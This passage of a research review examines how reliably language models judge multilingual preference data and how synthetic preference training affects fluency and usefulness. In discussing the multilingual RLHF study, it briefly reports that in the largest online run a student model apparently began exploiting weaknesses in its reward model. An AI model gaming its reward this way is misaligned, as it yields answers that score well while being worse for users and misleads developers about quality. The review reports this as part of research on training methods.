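Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four judges every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked the first answer about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it 54% of the time in English, 57% in Chinese and 59% in text that mixed the two. The usual correction is to run both orders and either average the results or keep only the pairs where the verdicts agree. The second method removes many of the close cases, so the remaining data are cleaner but easier.

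Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. Developers can correct for it by comparing answers of similar length, or by estimating how much length alone raises an answer's chance of being chosen and subtracting that effect.

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing or that of related models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measured it on a panel of GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by comparing each judge's score with the average of the other two. On a scale of 1 to 5, judges gave models from their own company only 0.025 points extra, and most of that came from the Google judge. The panel compared English sentences, so the bias could be larger in other languages. The standard remedy is to use a judge from a different company, but in a small language the only models that can read the text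 may be the ones that wrote it. Switching companies may not be enough either, if the Irish team was right that judges from three companies all favoured GPT's style.

Correcting for these biases makes a judge more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. Its repeated runs agreed well with each other, averaging 0.78 on a measure where 1 means identical markings. Its agreement with human annotators on the same measure was 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in isiXhosa. The measure is strict because it counts only passages with exactly the same boundaries, but giving credit for partial overlap raised the scores only to 0.20 and 0.17.

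### Agreement by language and task

Recent studies have compared model judges with people on several kinds of choice. *Who Pays More for Safety?* tested the choice closest to preference labelling, which is picking the more helpful of two answers. *IndicSafe* (2026) had 18 bilingual annotators check safety labels on 3,000 answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) had native speakers of five Indian languages check whether a model could recognise refusals. *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of African speech, compared model and human ratings of how well automatic transcripts kept the meaning of the reference text. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) had people and models judge whether translated conversations were satisfactory.

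| Study | Judge | Languages | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Pays More for Safety?* | GPT-5-mini | English, Korean, Chinese | Kappa of 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65 |
| *IndicSafe* | GPT-4o | Indian languages | Average kappa of 0.63 |
| *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* | Gemma 4 31B | Five Indian languages | Almost perfect, except in Telugu |
| *WAXAL* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Akan, Amharic | Correlation of 0.74 and 0.68 |
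| *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Including Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean | 75% of verdicts |

The Korean and Chinese results in *Who Pays More for Safety?* are encouraging because they are about as good as the English one. But with one speaker and about 100 pairs per language, sampling error could move a kappa by roughly 0.1 in either direction. Some of the choices were also easy, because each pair contained a model's normal answer and one from a version that no longer tended to refuse, so one answer could be a refusal of a harmless question. The researchers used the same judge for Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai but did not check it against speakers of those languages. They also told it to consider only helpfulness, so the results do not measure agreement on values.

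The reviewers in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* checked a model judge's refusal labels, which is easier than choosing between two competent answers. They could also see the judge's label, which may have made them more likely to accept it. Even so, the Telugu speaker rejected 68 of 320 labels. In every case, the judge had labelled the response a refusal, but the speaker thought the model had complied. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the disagreements. A second, newer judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed almost perfectly with the first in the Indian languages, including Telugu, so a developer who only compared the two judges would have missed the problem.

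People also disagree with one another, which limits how much agreement we can expect from a judge. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, pairs of annotators agreed 69% of the time in Bengali, 70% in Indonesian and 77% in Korean, and Gemini's 75% is in the same range. But a judge that always answered "yes" would have done about as well, because most annotators were satisfied with about 80% of the conversations. With labels this unbalanced, two annotators would agree about 67% of the time by chance, so the Indonesian annotators' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.09. The researchers point out that this doesn't mean people answered at random, but it's still unclear whether Gemini can find the conversations that went badly.

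Results for African languages vary more. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety test, found 80% agreement between the model judge and people in Swahili but less than 60% in Yoruba and Igbo. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95% agreement between a model judge and one Swahili speaker on whether English and Swahili statements meant the same. In one disagreement, the judge rated "they're still learning" and the Swahili "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness") as similar, while the speaker found the Swahili harsher. A difference like this could decide which of two pieces of advice a reader prefers.

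*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's scores with those of native speakers on 100 samples of language tutoring in ten African languages. The speakers usually gave higher scores than the model, and the gap was smallest for coherence and naturalness. Similar average scores do not show that the model and the speakers preferred the same answers, which is what matters for preference labels.

### The Bashkir study

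Bashkir is a Turkic language and a state language of Bashkortostan, a republic in Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) had six models write Bashkir and three others rate 126 of the texts on a scale of 1 to 5. The judges (pollux-judge-7b, M-Prometheus-7B and saiga_llama3_8b) were small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three native speakers rated 100 randomly chosen texts on the same scale and agreed with each other reasonably well.

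The researchers compared the two sets of scores using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if both put the texts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.462 for grammar, 0.334 for coherence and 0.162 for language correctness. The last figure could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

| Model that wrote the text | Grammar, judges | Grammar, speakers | Language, judges | Language, speakers |
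|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.75 | 1.81 | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.35 | 1.48 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.37 | 1.39 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 1.70 |

The judges gave GPT-2 base their highest average score for language correctness, but the speakers ranked it fifth of six. The judges' averages also stayed closer to the middle of the scale, ranging from 1.89 to 2.89 across the three criteria, while the speakers' ranged from 1.16 to 3.82.

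Arabov and Khaybullina also tried pairwise choice, and report that it reversed the order of the two best models. Mistral won 18 of its 34 comparisons and YandexGPT 16 of its 36, although direct scoring and the speakers had both put YandexGPT first. The reversal is slight, because direct scoring had put YandexGPT ahead only on grammar, by 0.06 points, and Mistral slightly ahead on the other two criteria. Neither model lost a pairwise comparison, so they must have tied whenever they were compared with each other, and the difference in wins came from comparisons with weaker models. The researchers suspect that the judges favoured longer texts, but did not test this. The speakers preferred YandexGPT by 0.6 to 0.9 points on every criterion, and neither format showed a difference that large.

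Because the judges were so small, the study is most relevant to teams that need a free model they can run themselves. A strong commercial model might do better in Bashkir, but stronger models also miss errors in wording. For *M-GATE*, linguists working in 30 languages wrote sentences with and without grammatical errors and kept the ones that models most often got wrong. In one Finnish example, three of five models accepted "Thaimaaseen" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan" ("to Thailand").

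Burkert and colleagues scored the models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, reached 0.36. That corresponds to about 68% correct if mistakes are evenly divided between missed errors and false alarms, though in practice the models mostly missed errors. On ordinary errors, the models tested scored between 0.68 and 0.94. As in the Irish results, a judge can reject obviously broken text and still be unable to identify which of two fluent answers contains the mistake.

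### How the language of the answers changes the verdict

Judges are also more accurate in some languages than in others, even on the same content. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B and two Qwen3 models, on exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. The judges had to pick the right answer over a wrong one. They did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 and the smaller Qwen3 model scored close to chance. The gap between English and other languages was smaller in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business.

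For most languages and models, accuracy depended more on the language of the answers than on the language of the question. Translating only the prompt into English is therefore unlikely to help a judge much. Translating the answers as well might help it assess their content, but would hide any difference in how natural they sound.

Sometimes the two answers are in different languages, for instance because a model has replied to a Swahili prompt in English. *Fairness or Fluency?* found that judges usually preferred the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some judges still preferred English and others did not. Judges may favour English because it is usually more predictable to them, but the paper found that predictability explained only part of the preference.

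Yin compared English and Chinese using 419 pairs of answers, in each of which one answer objectively followed the instructions better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated each pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English, and was told to preserve every mistake. Four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash) then judged all three versions of each pair. Changing the language changed 10.7 to 14.4% of their verdicts. All four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek's fell from 90.5% to 87.8%.

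The test did not include a version that merely reworded the English, so some of the changed verdicts may reflect sensitivity to wording in general. The judges showed no overall preference for English. When they compared a good answer with its Chinese translation, they called a tie 82 to 98% of the time, and otherwise picked the Chinese more often. English and Chinese are two of the best-resourced languages, so verdicts could well change more often for a language that the judge reads poorly.

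Direct scores also vary by language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same answers in 23 languages and found that average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored near the top, and English, French and Italian near the bottom. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. Judges tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about a text, but this explained only part of the difference.

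The direction of the bias is not settled, since several earlier studies found lower scores for low-resource languages and GPT-5.2 was stricter than speakers of ten African languages. The direction often doesn't matter for preference pairs, because if both answers are in the same language, a shift that affects them equally cancels out, as Z(x) does in DPO. The direction does matter when a developer keeps only answers above a fixed score. In one example, a reward model correctly ranked a good answer above a bad one in both English and Ukrainian, but the bad answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A single cut-off removed it in English and kept it in Ukrainian. Filtering synthetic data this way may let through more bad text in languages where nobody is available to check it.

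### What has followed M-RewardBench

The answers in that experiment came from M-RewardBench, which was for a time the standard test of multilingual judges. Released in 2024, it consists of preference pairs translated from English into 23 languages, covering chat, safety and reasoning. A judge gets a pair right by picking the answer marked as chosen in the English original. High accuracy therefore shows that a judge can reproduce English labels in translation, but it is not evidence that Hindi speakers would make the same choices. Many of the judges in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* exceeded 90%, so the test also does little to distinguish between good judges.

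No single test has replaced M-RewardBench, and *CroCo* (2026) still used it in May 2026 to check its judges. Other teams now combine it with tests that contain native material. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) adds a test that separates translated text from text by native speakers, because judges can favour translationese, the unnatural wording left by translation. *mR3* adds IndoPref, which has Indonesian prompts and judgments, and a multilingual test called MM-Eval. On this wider set, judges trained only on English data did best in English but fell behind in the other languages, so skill at judging English carries over only in part.

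### How researchers check their judges

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed how researchers use language models as judges outside English. Its search of the ACL Anthology in November 2025 found 650 papers on model judges, of which 49 also mentioned low-resource or multilingual work. In 33 of these, a model evaluated outputs. GPT models served as judges in 26 of the 33 and were the only judges in 10. Eight papers gave at least half of their coverage to low-resource languages, and in six of those eight, these languages were mainly South Asian. No Indigenous American or Pacific Island language appeared.

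Twenty-three papers compared their judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, two tested only its consistency, and eight did neither. The count of 23 overstates how well the judges were validated, because some teams checked the language where checking was easiest. One team built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with people only in English. Three of the eight papers that did neither used judges in low-resource languages. One of these relied on GPT-4o alone to assess Nepali, citing earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage as justification.

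The review also describes tests of older judges. In one, judges agreed with people less under direct scoring, particularly in Bengali and Odia, and agreement was also lower on answers with cultural nuances. In the Bashkir study, however, pairwise choice looked worse, so neither format is clearly safer for a small language. In another test, covering 25 languages, judges were inconsistent from one language to the next, with a kappa of about 0.3. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem.

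The reviewers left out papers in which a model labels data for analysis or training, because they consider this closer to ordinary annotation. This would exclude most synthetic preference data, so the 33 papers provide little evidence of how often developers check such labels. The omission matters because a bad judge of preference pairs changes what the student learns, whereas one used in an evaluation gives a model the wrong score.

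### Choices a developer can delegate

Models can make choices where the difference is plain, such as spotting refusals, answers in the wrong language and badly broken text. They can also judge correctness and helpfulness in languages they read well, as the Korean and Chinese results suggest. For smaller languages, a developer can sometimes change the task so that it needs only English. Burkert and colleagues had models translate sentences from English into another language and back, then asked the judges only whether the two English versions meant the same. The judges' scores correlated at 0.78 with those of professional annotators. This method can check meaning, but it doesn't measure how natural the text in the other language is.

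Even for these choices, the Telugu result is a reason to have native speakers check a sample without seeing the judge's labels. A small sample can reveal a serious problem. If a speaker agrees with the judge on 80 of 100 pairs, the true agreement rate is probably between 71% and 87%.

Whether a judge's disagreements with speakers are random or systematic matters as much as how often they occur. Suppose 90% of speakers prefer answer a to answer b, and the judge reproduces a random speaker's choice but reverses it at random 20% of the time. It then picks a in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two rewards shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but a still has the higher reward. More pairs would make the estimate of that gap more precise. But if the judge always favours secular comfort where speakers prefer religious comfort, more pairs only reinforce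 the wrong preference in the student. Overall agreement could still be 90% if such prompts make up a tenth of the data, so evaluations need to report agreement separately for each kind of prompt.

Native speakers should, for now, still judge which of two fluent answers is worded more naturally, at least in languages like Irish and Bashkir. Newer models may narrow the gap, but the check that used GPT-6 Luna concerned refusals, so it doesn't show whether they do. The case for letting models make choices about values is even weaker. These studies mostly measured correctness, safety, helpfulness or language, often against one to three speakers, who are too few to represent a community's values.

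## What training on synthetic preferences does to fluency and usefulness

A judge that overlooks unnatural wording can make the student model less fluent, but how much depends largely on which model wrote the answers being judged. When another model wrote them, the student picks up that model's wording along with the preferences. When the student wrote them, the judge can only choose among sentences the student already produces, and a Norwegian experiment found that such a student stays fluent even if its judge isn't. The evidence on usefulness is weaker, because most researchers measured it by asking another AI model, and most took their standard of a good answer from English.

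### How translationese gets into a model

Translationese is often grammatical and clear. Samuel and colleagues listed "gjøre en forskjell", a word-for-word Norwegian version of "make a difference", for their annotators as a phrase that sounds translated. Other cases are closer to errors. One model they trained wrote that Eurovision takes place "på en natt i mai", copying the "on" of "on a night in May", where a Norwegian would write "en natt i mai".

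Models pick up such wording from translated training texts, and perhaps also from the large amount of English in pretraining. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) had six open models describe 3,722 Wikipedia subjects in English, Chinese and French, and compared the models' vocabulary with that of human-written descriptions. A score of 0 means identical word frequencies, and two sets of human texts differ by 23 to 26. Llama 3.1 scored 26.8 in English, 31.5 in French and 33.3 in Chinese, and the other five models' vocabulary also differed more from human vocabulary outside English. Sentence structure showed no such pattern. Llama 3.1's English sentences differed more from human ones than its French or Chinese sentences did, so not all unnatural writing comes from English.

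Supervised fine-tuning copies wording directly, because it raises the probability of every word in the answers. DPO on a fixed file of pairs works with a difference instead. Each pair changes the model's parameters in proportion to

∇ log π(a | x) − ∇ log π(b | x)

where a is the chosen answer, b is the rejected one, and ∇ log π(a | x) is the direction of change that most increases the probability of a. Wording that both answers share appears in both terms and partly cancels. Wording found mainly in chosen answers becomes more frequent, and wording found mainly in rejected answers becomes rarer. Pairs of equally stiff translations should therefore do less damage than supervised training on the same texts. The worst case is a file in which the chosen answers are translations and the rejected ones are not.

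DPO can also reduce translationese. Guo and colleagues paired human-written Chinese answers, marked as chosen, with versions they had automatically made less natural, marked as rejected. Training on these pairs made the models' Chinese more natural by the same kind of measure, without lowering their scores on general tests. The method needs native writing but no new judgments from native speakers, so it might suit a language with a decent amount of written text but few available annotators.

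### Training on the student's own answers

When a student model trains on a fixed set of answers from other models, each pass through the set can make its writing more like theirs.

On-policy training starts with prompts alone. As in the reinforcement learning described earlier, the student learns from scores given to its own answers, and after each step the slightly changed student answers the next prompts. In the Norwegian study, the student wrote eight answers to each of 128 prompts in every step, and the researchers turned each score r into an "advantage":

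A = (r − m) / s

Here m is the mean of the eight scores for that prompt and s is their standard deviation. If four answers score 5 and four score 7, m is 6, s is about 1, and A is about −1 for the weaker answers and +1 for the better ones. Training changes the probability of each answer in proportion to A. An answer becomes more likely only if it scores above the average of the student's answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter if the judge is too harsh or too lenient about Norwegian in general.

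In on-policy training, the student writes every text, so the judge can change how often the student uses a phrase but cannot introduce a new one. The training therefore cannot supply fluency that the student lacks. The student must already have learned the language from a large amount of native text, which rules out many of the languages with the least data.

### The Norwegian experiment

Samuel and colleagues tested this in Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian. They started with NorMistral 11B, which is derived from the multilingual Mistral Nemo 12B and has extra pretraining on Norwegian. They fine-tuned it for one pass over the 1,000 English examples in LIMA, just enough to teach it to answer prompts, and then trained two models from the result.

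Both models used No Robots, a set of about 10,000 English prompts with human-written answers. The first trained on-policy on Norwegian translations of the prompts, with the chat version of Mistral Nemo as its judge. The second learned through supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the answers, which Tower-Plus 72B, a strong translation model, had translated into Norwegian. The researchers matched the number of training examples and used the judge itself as a third model for comparison.

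Each of the three models answered 100 prompts written by native speakers, which gave 300 pairs of answers. Five native speakers, all master's students in computing or language technology, judged which answer in each pair was more fluent or whether the two were equal. They were told to ignore accuracy, completeness and length. A model earned one point when more annotators preferred its answer, and half a point for a tie.

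The on-policy model won 67.5% of the points against the model trained on translated answers and 91.8% against its own judge, Mistral Nemo. The model trained on translated answers won 87.5% against the same judge. Most of the advantage over Mistral Nemo therefore probably came from the Norwegian pretraining that both students shared, and on-policy training added a smaller one. Annotators found the two students equally fluent on about a third of the 100 prompts, which implies roughly 51 wins and 16 losses for the on-policy model. Sampling error could move the 67.5% by about 7 percentage points either way. The researchers attributed the difference between the students mostly to occasional translationese from the model trained on translated answers.

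To test more variants than people could read, the team trained a fluency scorer. Its training data paired language learners' sentences with their corrections, and native sentences with versions translated into English and back. When annotators agreed on a winner, the scorer matched their choice 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than individual annotators matched the consensus. On a scale of 0 to 100, the on-policy model scored 92.2, the model trained on translations 85.7 and Mistral Nemo 65.3.

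Translating even the small LIMA set of 1,000 examples into Norwegian before the first stage lowered the final fluency score from 94.2 to 91.0, despite all the on-policy training that followed. This is a reason for caution about Qomhrá's Irish preference pairs, which are translations of the same LIMA answers, although Gemini may translate better and DPO uses the texts differently. Translation quality also mattered, with supervised students scoring between 68.2 and 85.7 depending on which of five translation models supplied their answers.

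The team then repeated the on-policy training with eight different judges.

| Judge | Judge's reading comprehension | Judge's fluency | Student's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.5 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 90.0 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.6 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
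| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91.7 | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.0 | 50.7 | 92.9 |

There was practically no correlation (0.067) between a judge's fluency and its student's. The students' scores varied so little that a correlation would be hard to detect, so the individual results are more convincing. Qwen 2.5 14B wrote the worst Norwegian of all the judges, but its student was as fluent as the rest.

All eight judges understood Norwegian well, scoring 86 to 92% on a reading test, so the experiment didn't test judges that read the language poorly, like the small models in the Bashkir study. Native speakers checked only one judge's student. The scores for the other students come from the automatic scorer. The team built it on NorMistral, which is also the students' base model, so it may favour the way they write.

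The main comparison also varied both the training method and the source of the answers. One student learned from scores given to its own answers, while the other learned by imitating translated ones. A comparison with DPO on a fixed set of translated preference pairs would have been closer to what many developers do, and might have shown a smaller advantage for on-policy training.

### Fluent Norwegian, English reference answers

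For each prompt, the judge in this experiment received the English answer from No Robots as well as the Norwegian text. It compared the student's answer with the English one, assessed it for correctness, style, safety, reasoning and conciseness, and gave it a score from 1 to 10. A reply in English could get at most 2. The instructions described the English answer as a reference point and not necessarily the only good approach.

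Even so, the reference could influence what the student learns to say. Suppose a grieving user writes in Norwegian, and the English reference recommends time, friends and perhaps a therapist. The student writes eight fluent replies, two of which offer religious comfort. If the judge scores those two slightly lower because they depart from the reference, the student will learn to offer religious comfort less often. Its Norwegian would be just as good, so an annotator who looks only at fluency would not notice the change.

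Samuel and colleagues did not test for this effect, and it may have been small or absent in their study. They asked people only about fluency, and measured usefulness with Norwegian rewriting and summarising tests judged by Llama 3.3 70B. The experiment is good evidence that a student can keep writing naturally when trained with a clumsy judge, but it doesn't show whose idea of a good answer the student learned.

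### Carrying English preferences into other languages

The multilingual studies mostly set out to make answers more useful. In an early large one, *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tuned Cohere's Aya 23 8B in 23 languages. They translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. One Cohere model answered in English, and the team translated its answers. Another, with stronger multilingual training, answered directly in each language. Cohere's reward model then chose between the two answers, and it rejected the translated one 91% of the time.

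The team deliberately put translations mostly on the rejected side, hoping to steer the student away from translationese. The DPO loss should have that effect. But the translated answers also came from a different model, so they may have been worse in content as well as wording, and nobody measured fluency separately.

The researchers compared DPO on these fixed pairs with online training, in which the student wrote new answers and the same reward model scored them. GPT-4 Turbo compared each tuned model with the original Aya and could declare a tie, so the table gives both wins and losses. Both are averaged over the 23 languages.

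| Training prompts | DPO, wins and losses | Online training, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 43.3% and 40.6% | 46.4% and 38.9% |
| 50,000 across five languages | 43.8% and 39.1% | 54.4% and 35.8% |
| 50,000 across 23 languages | 47.0% and 37.1% | 54.0% and 38.0% |
| 230,000 across 23 languages | 50.2% and 39.0% | 53.4% and 37.0% |

Online training did better in every row. With five training languages, it also improved the other 18 about as much as the average, so part of what the student learned applied across languages. More data helped DPO but not online training. In the largest online run, quality fell sharply after half a pass through the data, and Dang and colleagues suspect that the student had begun to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Training on its own answers protects the student's wording, but also gives it many chances to exploit such weaknesses.

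The student model was also trained towards preferences very close to those of its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, because the reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87% of comparisons. The main test prompts avoided culturally specific subjects, and the team warned that ShareGPT over-represents Western users. The results therefore measure general helpfulness as rated by an AI judge and don't measure how well the student reflects local values.

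She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, used English answers as the standard for mathematics. The student solves a word problem in English and then several times in another language, say Swahili. A translation model assigns each Swahili solution y a score:

score(y) = P(English solution | y)

The score of a Swahili solution y is the probability of the English solution as a translation of y. The higher-scoring solution in each pair becomes the chosen answer. The team then trained the student with DPO and had it write new solutions, running three rounds of this process.

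English is a sensible standard here because the arithmetic is the same in every language and models usually reason best in English. On a test called MSVAMP, one 7-billion-parameter model improved from 27.7 to 48.8% correct in Bengali, from 35.9 to 55.2% in Thai, and from 39.4 to 56.0% in Swahili. Its English score also rose, from 46.4 to 58.4%, although the preference pairs contained no English. On a second test, MGSM, the same model gained only about one point in Swahili and lost six in English, while a stronger starting model improved in every language. All of these scores come from automatic checks of the final number, so they don't measure how well the Swahili reads.

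The score measures agreement with the English solution, not correctness. This is usually harmless in arithmetic. But among replies to the grieving user, the Swahili reply that translates most closely into the English one would rank highest under the same rule, and any local difference would lower a reply's score.

In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) transferred preferences, rather than answers, from English to other languages. They used a model tuned with DPO as a reward model, because the DPO loss contains a reward for each answer that grows as tuning makes the answer more probable. To score a Spanish answer, they gave a model tuned on English preferences the English version of the prompt, with an instruction to reply in Spanish. They then calculated how much more probable the tuned model made the Spanish answer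 than its reference model did, and subtracted a penalty for length. The student wrote ten answers per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO.

They checked the method by taking 100 pairs per language and comparing its choices with GPT-4o's.

| How the answer received its score | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, answer left in its language | 71% | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
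| Prompt and answer both in the language | 71% | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 71% | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |
| Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 65% | 62% | 61% | 62% | 63% |

Translating the answers into English lowered agreement to about chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that the translations distorted the answers. Given an error of about 9 points either way with samples of 100, their own method did about as well as a reward model trained on real votes. But agreement of 61 to 69% with another AI model is modest.

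Two rounds of training on 3,000 prompts raised the student model's average win rate by 12.7%, as scored by an AI judge. Correcting for answer length cut the gain to 6.0%, so about half of it may reflect longer answers. The main experiments used English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. But the team also tested Bengali, Swahili and Thai, and reports that the method works for lower-resource languages.

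The starting model had learned its English preferences from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. A French answer therefore counted as better if it matched what GPT-4 had scored highly in English, and no French speaker took part at any stage.

### Fixed pairs that the student wrote

*CroCo* keeps the convenience of a fixed dataset but uses the student's own answers. Before training, the student writes 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them all. The chosen answer is the one with the highest score. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average, because earlier work in English had found that training works better with a moderately bad rejected answer than with the very worst. The student is then trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was trained only on English preferences, though its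 base model was multilingual.

The researchers translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and tried the method on two student models, EuroLLM-9B and a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. On tests of reading, knowledge and grammar, EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 comparisons, mostly by about a point, and Aya hardly changed. Supervised training on translated answers did much worse, lowering Aya's Italian score by as much as 11 points. It also lowered EuroLLM's score on a Danish test of recognising ungrammatical sentences from 48.2 to 37.6, while DPO on the model's own Danish answers raised the score to 49.8. The Danish test measures how well a model recognises errors, not how well it writes, but the drop is consistent with the Norwegian finding about translated answers.

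*CroCo* attributes its gains to training the student on answers it wrote itself. When EuroLLM was trained on all seven languages in one run, its average gain was about 0.4 points with pairs of its own answers and 0.2 with pairs from the small Aya model. The difference is small, and Aya is also a weaker writer, so the test does not cleanly separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effect of their quality.

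The researchers also tried online training, which scores new answers as the model trains, but in Danish this did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Dang and colleagues had found online training clearly better than training on fixed pairs, but their fixed pairs came from other models. The two results are consistent if what matters is that the student wrote the answers, whether before or during training. The Danish test is weak evidence for this because it covered one language and used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

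Two AI judges compared the tuned models' open-ended writing with that of the originals. The table gives the small Aya model's win rates after tuning, corrected for answer length. A win rate of 50% would mean no change.

| Language | Qwen3.6-35B as judge | Magistral Small as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 66.3% | 53.7% |
| German | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| Spanish | 61.3% | 54.9% |
| Danish | 61.0% | 49.3% |
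| Italian | 60.7% | 50.4% |
| French | 60.1% | 53.5% |
| English | 55.5% | 47.4% |

With Qwen as the judge, the students improved in every language. With Magistral, the gains were smaller in four languages and practically zero in Italian, and there were slight losses in Danish and English. Tuning also brought the students closer to larger Gemma 3 models in most languages by Qwen's scores, but only in English by Magistral's.

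The researchers trusted Qwen more because it scored 91% on M-RewardBench, while Magistral scored 79%. But that test uses translated English labels, so it favours the judge that better reproduces English preferences. The students may instead have learned to write what Qwen models rate highly, because the reward model that chose their training pairs was built on a Qwen model. A Qwen judge would then overstate the improvement. The study had no human judges, so there is no way to tell.

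The same doubt applies to the results for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. After EuroLLM was tuned separately for each language, Qwen rated the tuned model above the original in all four, most clearly in Galician and Welsh. Tuning narrowed the gap with Gemma 3 12B only in Galician and Maltese, and Magistral rated the tuned Galician model above Gemma. These results are among the few for languages with very little data. They are encouraging but limited, because no speaker of Maltese or Irish has confirmed that the answers are better or read naturally.

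### Slovene translation and a Kazakh chat model

Usefulness is easier to define for a translator than for a chat model. In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) wanted an open model that could translate long English documents into Slovene without supervision. Their starting model, GaMS-9B, often answered in the wrong language or stopped partway.

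The researchers had GaMS and EuroLLM translate Wikipedia and news articles and built about 35,000 preference pairs. In a quarter of the pairs, the rejected translation was in the wrong language or cut short. In another fifth, they created the rejected translation by adding an unwanted label, such as "Slovene translation:", to the start of a good one. For the remaining 55%, they used scores from COMET, an automatic metric that predicts how people would rate a translation. They kept a pair only if its two translations' scores differed by more than 0.05, to avoid treating noise as a preference.

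After DPO, the share of unseen Wikipedia articles whose translation was truncated or in the wrong language fell from 13% to 0.8%. The rate for EuroLLM, the other source of translations, was 1.4%, so the student made these errors less often than either model that supplied its data. The result is solid because a program can check for these errors reliably. The whole project took about 124 hours on single GPUs, not counting the search for good settings.

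The evidence on finer differences in quality is less direct. The average COMET score rose from 0.698 to 0.735, but COMET was also used to choose more than half of the training pairs, so a higher score was to be expected. On SloBench, a public test with hidden reference translations, the gains were small and EuroLLM stayed ahead. No Slovene speaker rated the translations. Vajda and colleagues plan to use the model to produce training data for other Slovene models, and any translationese that COMET misses would spread to those models.

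For *The Development of Small-Scale Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Kadyrbek, Tuimebayev and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.94 billion parameters from scratch on Kazakh news, literature, textbooks and academic writing, along with some of the mixed Kazakh and Russian text common in Kazakhstan. After the model was instruction-tuned, 52 users talked to it over two months on the university's chat platform, and the researchers turned their feedback into human preference pairs. To reduce annotation work, the researchers also generated a second set of pairs automatically from their instruction data.

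Kadyrbek and colleagues trained a Kazakh model with a version of DPO that adds terms to keep learning stable when preferences are few and noisy. They report that, in their own qualitative and task-specific assessments, the model was more factual, more coherent and more faithful to Kazakh culture than instruction-tuned and multilingual alternatives. They attribute these gains to monolingual training and DPO together. The separate contribution of the synthetic pairs is therefore unclear, and the study supports building a dedicated Kazakh model more strongly than it supports using synthetic pairs.

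## How the generator's cultural assumptions reach the student

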